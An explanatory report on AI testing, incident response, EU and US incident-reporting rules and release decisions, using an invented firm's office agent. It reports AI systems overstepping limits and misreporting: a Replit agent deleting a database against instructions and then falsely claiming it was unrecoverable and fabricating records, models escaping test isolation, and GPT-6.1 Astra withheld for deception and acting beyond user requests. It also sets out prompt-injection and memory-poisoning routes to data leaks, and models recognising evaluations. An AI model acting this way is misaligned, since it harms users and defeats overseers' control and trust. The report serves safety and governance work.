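Testing a model under favorable conditions is useful when a developer hopes to rule out a dangerous ability. A model that fails with every advantage would probably also fail without those advantages. If it succeeds, the developer loses its simplest argument for safety and must show that safeguards or defenders would prevent the harm. OpenAI warned the public about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) because it could not rule out the Critical level, before it had shown that the model reached that level.

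### Worn-out tests and tests that models recognize

If the strongest models all complete Zero Energy, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators call such a test saturated. It can still show whether a weaker model has caught up, but further improvement in the strongest models won't change their scores.

In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value for additional reasons, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). This benchmark gives a model real software problems and uses automated tests to check its repairs. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first fault raises scores and the second lowers them, so nobody can correct the result by adding or subtracting a few points.

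Harder tests help with saturation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, which sets challenges on real software and hardware at four levels:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The unsolved Elite challenges can still show improvement in later models. The difficulty labels are imperfect, though. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model has reached its limit at the first level where it struggles.

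Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination, which occurs when test material gets into training data. In July 2026, NIST published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The first three tasks involve image analysis. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot faulty questions, so an independent reviewer should inspect them before the test begins.

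Neither remedy works if a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't prove that the model changed its behavior. But if a model takes more care when it suspects a test, its trials don't represent ordinary use, and 3,000 trials without a failure provide no reliable upper bound on its failure rate in service.

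Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real work, as the firm did with last year's mail, and by removing clues such as invented company names. They can also examine the model's written reasoning and internal activity, which may show whether it treated the task as a possible test or deliberately underperformed. The European Commission's chapter provides for this access where appropriate.

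As a simpler check, the firm can compare how often the agent tries to send unneeded restricted files in the test and in everyday work, using the same definition and script for both. If the agent does so in 1 percent of test tasks and 4 percent of similar everyday tasks, the firm should base its decision on the higher figure while it looks for the cause.

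## Incident response: limiting harm and establishing its cause

Suppose the engineering firm has repaired its approval process and given the office agent to all 400 employees. On October 12 a supplier phones to ask why an email from the firm included the price of a confidential bid and was copied to an unfamiliar address. The hold on restricted material let the email through because it checks only for attached files and copied passages, and the agent had put the price in its own words. The firm had recorded this gap when it tested the hold. It now has to act before it knows the cause of the incident. The firm, dates and figures are again invented.

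### From the first alarm to closure

The stages of incident response are detection, triage, containment, recovery, investigation, notification and closure. They overlap, and responders may have to return to containment after a discovery late in an investigation.

The firm learned of its leak from a phone call, four days after the email was sent. To detect incidents, OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, summarized in the company's May 2026 governance framework, relies on its own monitoring, staff and users, as well as regulators, the press and reviews of activity on and off its platform. The outside channels matter because internal ones can fail. A Reuters report carried by Calcalist describes how OpenAI and outside experts searched old logs to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done earlier in 2026. It also mentions indications that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic detected such incidents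 as they happened.

Triage settles whether the event is an incident, how severe it is and who must hear about it immediately. The firm's duty manager asks whether the harm is continuing, how far it could spread and whether anyone can reverse it. Disclosing one price causes a limited loss, but the same fault could affect 400 mailboxes, so the manager rates the incident as severe. OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. An agent that breaks into another company's server could fall under both plans, so a developer should decide beforehand which team leads. Otherwise each team may assume that the other has notified the victim.

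Containment stops further harm. The supplier calls at 14:05, and by 14:13 the manager has switched off the agent's outside mail, within the 10-minute limit the firm set when it wrote its threat model. Staff then find two more replies copied to the same address. The firm had also planned to list all leaked material within an hour, but it misses that target by two days because a search for copied text can't find other paraphrases.

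Recovery restores useful service and repairs what harm it can. The firm changes the bid price, although it can't undo the disclosure of the old one to the unknown recipient. It also lets ten employees use outside mail again, with a colleague reading every message before it is sent.

Investigation establishes the cause, scope and effects of an incident. Notification of affected people, suppliers and authorities often takes place while the investigation is still going on. The firm closes the incident when the leak has stopped, the repair has passed a retest, the affected people know, and each remaining task has an owner and a due date. Turning off outside mail is a temporary measure, so it is not enough to close the incident.

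OpenAI's procedure has the same main parts. Longer-term repairs follow the investigation, and the company separately checks whether any law requires a report. The published summary doesn't give a severity scale, time limits or the name of the person who can order a shutdown, and OpenAI promises a written retrospective only "if needed". Outsiders therefore can't tell how quickly the procedure works.

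### Containing harm before anyone knows the cause

The duty manager can decide whether to switch off outside mail before knowing why the agent disclosed the price. Suppose a day without outside mail costs $4,000 in delayed work, and another leak would cost $200,000. Switching it off is worthwhile if the chance of another leak that day is above 2 percent ($4,000 ÷ $200,000), even if the manager thinks a false alarm is far more likely.

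The investigation needs a higher standard of evidence than the containment decision. If the firm blames the wrong cause, it will repair the wrong thing and switch the agent back on with the fault still there. An early guess can also become the official explanation, so the log should record the reason for containment as "possible continuing leak" rather than "model fault".

Some containment measures are specific to AI:

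| Action | What it can stop | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | Behavior that arrived with the latest version | Older flaws, including some that the update had repaired |
| Remove a tool | Harm that depends on that tool, such as sending mail | Other routes, such as shared folders or calendar invitations |
| Restrict accounts | Misuse by known people or groups | Attackers who open new accounts |
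| Add a filter | Requests or outputs that resemble the known case | Rewordings, and ordinary work that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Cancel passwords and access keys | Further use of access that the agent or an attacker holds | Files they have already copied |
| Suspend the service | New use through the developer | Scripts or scheduled jobs that the agent has left on other machines |

The right choice depends on what responders know. Restoring an earlier model makes sense when trouble begins soon after an update, as when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025. It does little if the cause is a stolen password. The effect of removing a tool is easier to predict, because an agent without a working mail connection can't send mail, whatever the model does.

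Containment can also destroy evidence. Restarting the agent might erase its session memory, and an emergency filter changes the system that investigators want to study. If containment can wait a few minutes, responders should first save the conversation, the documents the agent read, its tool calls, its instructions and permissions, and the exact model version. If an outside company supplies the model, the firm should ask the supplier to keep that version available.

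None of the measures in the table works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer can release a corrected version, ask hosting sites to remove the old one and warn users, but it can't change or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. It also lacks logs from those copies, so it may never learn how many people suffered the same harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant in NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

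### Establishing the cause

The firm's investigators find that the supplier had forwarded a brochure containing hidden instructions for any AI agent to mention current bid prices and copy its replies to an outside address. They also learn that the model's developer had updated it on October 5, three days before the leak. Either fact alone could be a convincing explanation for the leak.

To separate them, the investigators rebuild the mailbox with decoy files and run the same task 50 times under each of four conditions. The table shows how often the agent disclosed a price.

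| | Brochure with hidden text | Brochure without hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Model after the update | 11 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

In these trials, the leak occurred only when the hidden text and the new model were both present. This result supports going back to the earlier version for now, but it doesn't prove that version is safe. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, 50 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 percent.

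The experiment shows why the agent sent the price, but not why the firm deployed a new model without repeating its tests or why nobody had closed the paraphrase gap. If investigators blamed only the malicious brochure, they would miss both failures, and the next attacker could use a different document. The root cause therefore often includes people's decisions as well as the model's behavior.

Investigators sometimes can't run such an experiment because the old model is gone or nobody kept the agent's instructions. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners struggled with logs scattered across many machines. They also cite earlier work on activity logs, which may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Investigators may then have to report two plausible causes and say what evidence would have distinguished them.

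The firm should check an agent's explanation of an incident against logs and other records that the agent can't edit. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* describes a case from July 2025 in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions had explicitly ruled out such actions. The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, and fabricated records. A responder who believed this claim might have given up on recovering the data, so the firm should also test its backups directly.

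### The incident record

At the end, the firm should have a record that a person who wasn't involved could follow.

| Output | Entry in the firm's record |
|---|---|
| Timeline | October 5: model update. October 8, 10:52: first disclosure. October 12, 14:05: supplier calls; 14:13: outside mail off |
| Affected people | The team preparing the bid, and the supplier whose message the attacker used |
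| Harm | An unknown outsider received the price in three emails |
| Model and system version | Agent 3.4 with the October 5 model; mail filter and hold both on |
| Chain of events | The agent read the brochure, opened the bid and paraphrased the price; the hold missed it; the reply left |
| Root cause | The new model followed the hidden text; the firm had not retested after the update; the hold couldn't recognize paraphrases |
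| Corrective action | The agent can no longer open bids while answering outside mail; updates wait for a retest; the head of IT owns both changes |
| Remaining uncertainty | Who owns the outside address, and whether earlier paraphrases went to other people |

The entry on uncertainty affects how far readers can rely on the other entries. If the firm keeps mail logs for only two weeks, "three emails" means three that it could find. The harmful behavior was possible by October 5, so a search that began with the October 8 email could miss earlier cases.

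Commitment 9 of the EU Code's safety and security chapter sets out similar contents for incident reports on the largest models. The provider records the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of the model's involvement. The provider also records its own response and any actions it recommends to authorities. It must supply a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Finally, it reports any related patterns found in monitoring, such as a series of near misses.

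### Deadlines under the EU Code

The Code doesn't make authorities wait for the root cause. The initial report covers everything in the previous paragraph except the root cause analysis and the patterns, and the provider may state that it lacks some of the information. The time limit runs from the moment the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
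|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a break-in is shorter than for a death, presumably because an attack can spread to other victims while the provider investigates. These deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". A provider must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. Otherwise, a provider could delay its report by investigating slowly.

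While the incident remains unresolved, the provider updates the report at least every four weeks. It submits a final report, with the complete analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident is resolved when the provider has taken measures to repair the harm where possible and to assess and reduce the related risks. For example, if a provider learns on June 1 that its model was involved in a serious break-in, the initial report is due by June 6. If the provider files on that day, updates are due by July 4 and August 1. If it resolves the incident on August 10, the final report is due by October 9, 130 days after it learned of the break-in. The Code sets no deadline for resolution, so a hard case could remain open much longer, although the updates would continue.

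Providers must keep the documentation for at least five years. The Code states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may make companies less afraid to report, but a victim can still use the same facts in a lawsuit.

### Reporting laws in December 2026

In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers a way to meet Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 73 instead covers providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or education.

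| | EU Code (for Article 55) | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What they report | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Safety incidents, with definitions close to California's after amendment |
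| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread or critical infrastructure cases | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Status in December 2026 | Duty in force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Largely without effect until December 2027 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

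The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents. Since then, the Digital Omnibus has amended the Act, taking effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter to December 2, 2027 for one large group of high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to ComplexDiscovery. Article 73 is in another chapter, but section 1 contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers very few systems.

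The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague. California's list is narrower in most respects. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, as well as death or injury from stolen weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to elicit the deception.

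If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, California doesn't require a report, but the EU Code requires the provider to report a serious breach within five days. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring and the developer catches it before any harm occurs, California may require a report, although the event doesn't fit the EU's list of harms. One death after bad medical advice from a chatbot could be reportable in the EU but well below California's catastrophic threshold. The engineering firm's leak would probably fall outside all four regimes, although its contracts might require it to tell the client.

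It is unclear which incidents even the largest developers must report under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, "RubyGems", although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

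A company in doubt can report early and correct the report later. *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*, a practical guide to Article 73, recommends opening a case before causation is proved, and says a report that clearly notes its uncertainties is generally safer than a late one. The possible fine is another reason to report early. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

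### Why incident counts are weak measures of risk

Reporting laws will produce totals, and people will be tempted to rank companies by them. A total says little about risk without exposure, meaning how often people used the system in circumstances where the harm could have occurred. Suppose an AI assistant has caused 12 data leaks in a year:

| Exposure | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 60 million | 0.2 leaks per million conversations |
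| Users | 400,000 | 30 leaks per million users |
| Conversations in which the assistant could send mail | 1.5 million | 8 leaks per million such conversations |
| Messages containing an attack | 3,000 | 4 leaks per 1,000 attacks |

Every rate in the table is correct, but none is of much use to a customer who never connects the assistant to email. A bank that expects frequent attacks should look at the last rate. A rival product with 12 leaks in 2 million conversations has the same number of leaks but 30 times the rate per conversation. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison because companies seldom publish the exposure figures.

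The count also depends on how many incidents people notice and report. Suppose a company had 120 leaks last year and detected 10 percent of them, so it reported 12. This year it has 60 leaks, but better monitoring detects half of them, so it reports 30. Reported leaks rise by 150 percent even though actual leaks fell by half.

Rao and colleagues give reasons to expect heavy underreporting. Their review, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants from government, companies and universities. Participants described a lack of incentives to report, uncertainty about where to report harmful model behavior, and disagreement over who must fix a problem. Some harms are also too diffuse for any one victim to recognize. If a hiring tool slightly lowers the scores of thousands of applicants, each may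 assume that someone else was better qualified. The review collects experts' views and doesn't measure how many incidents go unreported, so nobody can use it to correct published incident totals.

Participants also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and each public database uses its own criteria. In November 2026 the AI incidents monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,273 incidents and hazards drawn from news reports. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) labels an outage of several chatbots an incident because thousands of people lost access. Such an outage would hardly count as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure under EU law.

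The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, assigned a single number, 1633, to an event of July 2026. The database's *Supply chains* describes the event as 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Another database could reasonably have counted 19 incidents. Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. The same database added about 100 entries between August and October 2025, but some of the events described in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) had come to light late or waited for processing, so the number of entries added does not necessarily show how dangerous those months were.

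Official incident totals will also be incomplete. Jones Walker notes that providers of high-risk systems who are already subject to equivalent reporting rules, such as EU cybersecurity law, will generally have to report only fundamental-rights violations under the AI Act. A count based only on AI Act reports would therefore miss many failures in banks and power companies.

It can also be hard to tell how much harm an AI system caused. Suppose a health chatbot has a million users, of whom 2,000 would go to hospital in a year because of a mistake with their medicines even if the chatbot didn't exist. If its advice causes 40 more admissions, there will be 2,040 in total, and most records won't show which 40 the chatbot caused. Counting every user's admission exaggerates the harm about fiftyfold, while counting only proven cases may miss nearly all of it. A comparison with similar people who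 didn't use the chatbot would be better evidence than either count.

### Tens of thousands of incidents under investigation

A widely repeated figure from September 2026 combines these problems. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources. Two days later, *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (Kanchwala, 2026) repeated the figure, crediting Axios, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

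The Axios article counts any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, from hijacking websites to trying to avoid monitoring. The total includes both internal tests and real use, and both successful and failed attempts. In some of the tests, staff were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Most cases had caused no known harm outside the companies. Many would therefore be red-team findings or near misses under this report's definitions, and California's law wouldn't count deception that a test was designed to elicit.

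Mills also says the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, which gives a rough denominator. Anthropic had reported that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5 percent of runs when it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, and it would take about 1.3 million runs to produce 20,000. But ordinary tasks don't force a model to choose between escaping and failing, so the 1.5 percent rate isn't a valid estimate for them.

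The figure is still a reason for concern. In cases already public, OpenAI agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Even if 99.9 percent of 20,000 cases were harmless, 20 would remain, and one could be very serious. The total also suggests that investigators had a lot of material to sort through, which makes triage more important.

The European Commission has since asked both companies for more specific information about how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). To calculate an incident rate from the answers, the Commission would also need the number of runs, separate figures for tests and real use, and the share of activity that the companies could monitor.

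## Weighing the evidence in a release decision

By December the engineering firm has spent two months repairing its office agent after the leaked bid price, and only ten employees can use it for outside mail. The firm has clean test results, a red-team report that includes one attack it has not blocked, and the record of October's incident. It must decide whether to let the other 390 employees use the agent for outside mail again. A developer with a new model faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. It needs a rule for making a decision from evidence that is usually mixed, preferably a rule written before it sees the results.

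### The procedure in the EU Code

Measure 4.1 of the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires a developer to set measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The developer must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add what the model tends to do or an estimate of the risk. It may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside the Code's fixed list of four. At least one tier must lie beyond the level the model has reached. The developer must also explain how the tiers show whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

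The developer must then apply these criteria with a safety margin, because the model may gain abilities after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and safeguards may fail. Suppose a cyber tier begins where a model completes 50 percent of a set of attack tasks, and a new model completes 42 percent. The new model's score is below the tier, but if the previous model gained ten percentage points when testers spent another month improving its tools, the developer should expect a similar gain and treat the new model as having already reached the tier.

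Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed with developing the model, using it or putting it on the market only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a written report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable, lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describes how it made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. The list of conditions is especially useful to a regulator. If a developer has written that its case depends on a filter that stops 99 percent of attacks, and a researcher then publishes an attack that gets past the filter half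 the time, the developer can't easily argue that nothing has changed.

The Code doesn't say how many deaths or how much damage would be acceptable, so the developer has to decide. The developer also doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval before release, because the report is due only by the time the model goes on the market. A developer could follow every step with lax criteria, although it would have to defend them in writing.

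### Company frameworks in December 2026

In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended setting risk thresholds in advance and pausing if the matching safeguards aren't ready. All the large developers now have some version of this practice, but they differ in what they do when the evidence is unclear.

OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. Under the framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company slowed Astra's release on these grounds in August 2026.

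The framework's final step is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so test scores inform the decision without determining it. The published tiers also have two gaps when compared with the Code:

- There are none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can address better by monitoring after release. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk, though the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain them.
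- Tier 3, the highest cyber tier, has nearly the same definition as the Critical level that OpenAI says Astra reached. If Astra is in Tier 3, the May framework has no higher cyber tier left, and the Code would require one.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which sets the Critical level, still governs its most serious risks. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. A model can therefore pass the first review and fail the second, which is useful because releasing a model to a million customers creates risks that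 don't arise when a few hundred employees use it.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on published risk reports that explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. In August, days before OpenAI slowed Astra, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. It does the same before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

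OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to similar concerns in August. OpenAI slowed down because it was uncertain about what its model could do, while Anthropic continued because it was confident in its safeguards. Anthropic's approach is reasonable if people have tried hard to get past the safeguards and failed. Otherwise, a developer should wait, even if it has written a long report.

### What each kind of evidence does in a safety case

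A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. OpenAI describes safety cases for AI training as an aspiration, partly because new and unexpected behavior appears at each level of ability. Even an imperfect safety case is useful because a reader can see which claim fails if a piece of evidence turns out to be wrong.

The engineering firm's case for restoring outside mail has four main claims. After October, the firm replaced its requirement about held messages with a broader one. Restricted information, in any wording, may now reach an outsider in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks. Its testers planted an unusual decoy figure in each file so they could recognize paraphrases. As before, all the firm's figures are invented.

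| Claim | Evidence | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary work, the agent discloses restricted information in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | TEVV: no disclosures in 30,000 tasks based on a random sample of recent work | Supported, with almost no margin |
| An outsider can't make the agent disclose it | Red teaming: three reproducible routes, two of them repaired | False while one route is open |
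| The tests resemble actual use | Incident record: October's leak followed a model update that nobody had retested | Reasonable until the next update |
| Staff would notice a leak and stop it quickly | Incident record: staff switched off outside mail 8 minutes after the supplier's call, but 4 days after the first leak | True of stopping, false of noticing |

TEVV supports the estimate in the top row. Red teaming challenges the claim about outsiders, and a single confirmed success refutes it. The incident record tests assumptions behind the other evidence. Before October, the firm had timed how long its staff took to shut off the agent and might have felt well prepared. The incident showed that the shutdown worked but depended on a supplier happening to call.

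OpenAI learned something similar from tests in which its models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Even a perfect measurement of hacking ability would not have shown whether the test environment could contain the models.

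A developer that publishes enough detail about an incident can also help others check their assumptions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behavior from the previous six months. Other developers that rely on the same kind of isolation or monitoring can ask whether they would have caught that behavior.

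### Why a good average can't cancel an open route

By the 3/n rule, 30,000 clean trials put the 95 percent upper limit on the disclosure rate at almost exactly 1 in 10,000, so the firm barely meets its requirement. A single disclosure would have raised the limit to about 1.6 in 10,000. The firm would need about 60,000 clean trials for a twofold safety margin.

The requirement also allows more disclosures than it seems to. If 400 employees each give the agent 20 tasks a day, it performs 8,000 tasks a day, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean an average of four disclosures every five days. The true rate may be far lower, and most disclosures would matter less than a leaked bid, but the firm should have calculated this when it set the requirement.

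The red team found these routes:

| Route | Successes before repair | Repair | Successes after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a brochure makes the agent include a bid price in its reply | 11 of 50 | The agent can't open bids while answering outside mail | 0 of 300 |
| A meeting request makes the agent copy figures into a calendar invitation | 14 of 50 | The agent can't invite outside guests | 0 of 300 |
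| An email makes the agent remember a stranger's address as that of the firm's lawyers | 9 of 60 | None yet; the supplier needs six weeks to change the memory feature | Still open |

The open route gets around both of the firm's main safeguards. Days after the attacker's email, an employee asks the agent to send the lawyers the latest bid. The agent isn't answering outside mail, so it can open the file. The stored note also makes the recipient look like part of the project, so the system doesn't ask anyone to approve the message.

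Suppose a manager who wants to restore outside mail combines all the results. Nine disclosures in 30,060 trials is about 3 in 10,000, which is over the limit. If the manager then ran another 60,000 ordinary tasks without a disclosure, the combined rate would fall to 9 in 90,060, just under the limit, even though the agent had not changed and the attack would still work 15 percent of the time. The combined rate depends mostly on how many ordinary tasks the firm chooses to run. A competitor will send only the attack, so the low rate in ordinary work offers no protection.

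An open finding doesn't settle the decision either. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants successfully attacked all 13 models, so a rule against releasing anything with a known attack would have blocked all of them. The firm needs to know who could use the attack, how much harm it would do, which other safeguards would limit that harm, and whether the attacker could do the same thing without the agent. If the memory route worked only for someone who already controlled a manager's account, that person could open the bid and copy it. The agent would add little risk, and the firm should spend its time protecting accounts.

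Anyone with an email address can try the memory route. The loss is permanent, and what happened in October suggests that staff might not notice it for days. The finding therefore weighs heavily against restoring outside mail.

### General release, restriction or delay

While the firm waits for the supplier's repair, it can restore outside mail for everyone, give everyone the agent without the sending tool, or withdraw the agent. As in October, a day without outside mail costs $4,000 and a leaked bid costs $200,000. A day without the agent costs $10,000.

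| Option | Cost of six weeks' lost work | Effect on the open route | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore outside mail for all 400 | None | Each attempt succeeds about 15% of the time | An outsider can obtain a bid |
| Give all 400 the agent without sending | $120,000 | The agent can't send the file | An employee may copy a false address from the agent |
| Withdraw the agent until the repair | $300,000 | No agent to attack | Staff lose functions that the attack doesn't affect |

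Removing the sending tool for 30 working days costs the firm as much as 0.6 leaked bids. At a 15 percent success rate, about four attempts would cause that loss on average. The firm has no good estimate of how many attempts to expect, but it had at least one attacker in October, and an attacker who finds a working method has a reason to repeat it. The firm's calculation also omits losses to its clients, whose plans are in some of the files and who gain little from faster mail at the firm.

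These numbers are debatable, but the firm decided before the first red-team exercise that outside mail would stay off if an outsider could obtain a decoy bid. The cost estimate doesn't justify an exception, so general release is not an option.

Release without the sending tool is the best choice if it closes the route. The red team repeats the attack 60 times on the restricted agent. No file leaves, but in five trials the agent writes the false address into a draft, and a busy employee might press "send". The firm therefore makes employees choose the recipient from the company directory themselves. With that change, it can give the restricted agent to all 400 employees. The ten who still have outside mail must lose it too, because the memory route doesn't depend on what the agent writes and a colleague reading the message might trust the false address.

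Withdrawal would be better if the firm couldn't switch off sending separately, or if the attack did harm inside the firm, such as by showing one client's plans to the firm's team working for that client's rival. It would also make more sense if the repair took two days instead of six weeks.

The firm should write down what would change its decision. It plans to restore outside mail to 50 employees once the repair has withstood 300 varied attacks, and to expand after a month without a disclosure. With 50 employees, the agent would perform about 1,000 tasks a day, so even a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks would mean about one disclosure every two weeks instead of four a week. The firm would test again after a model update, a new tool or a reported attack.

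### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons: the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception, and it was willing to go beyond a user's request without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help.

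The reasons OpenAI disclosed are general. They show which behaviors worried the company, but not how often those behaviors occurred or how much harm they could have done. "The bar" is the company's own judgment. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the released information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford adds that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorization. An outsider therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than models already on sale or whether OpenAI had raised its standard.

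The published frameworks don't settle how to weigh such evidence. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior, and in the May framework the loss-of-control tiers that cover deception and unauthorized action are still mostly "exploratory". A company can reasonably refuse to release a model for reasons its framework doesn't yet measure well, but the same freedom would let it approve the next model for equally vague reasons.

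Deception also affects the rest of a safety case. If a model falsely reports that it has completed a task or stayed within its permissions, testers who rely on its reports will record failures as successes. To trust the other scores, they then need logs that the model can't alter. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause, so a repaired version would need new tests.

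Baronchelli compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair if the failure is severe and the company can't contain it. But it is too strict as a general rule because every current model fails sometimes, so the developer has to judge how often and how badly.

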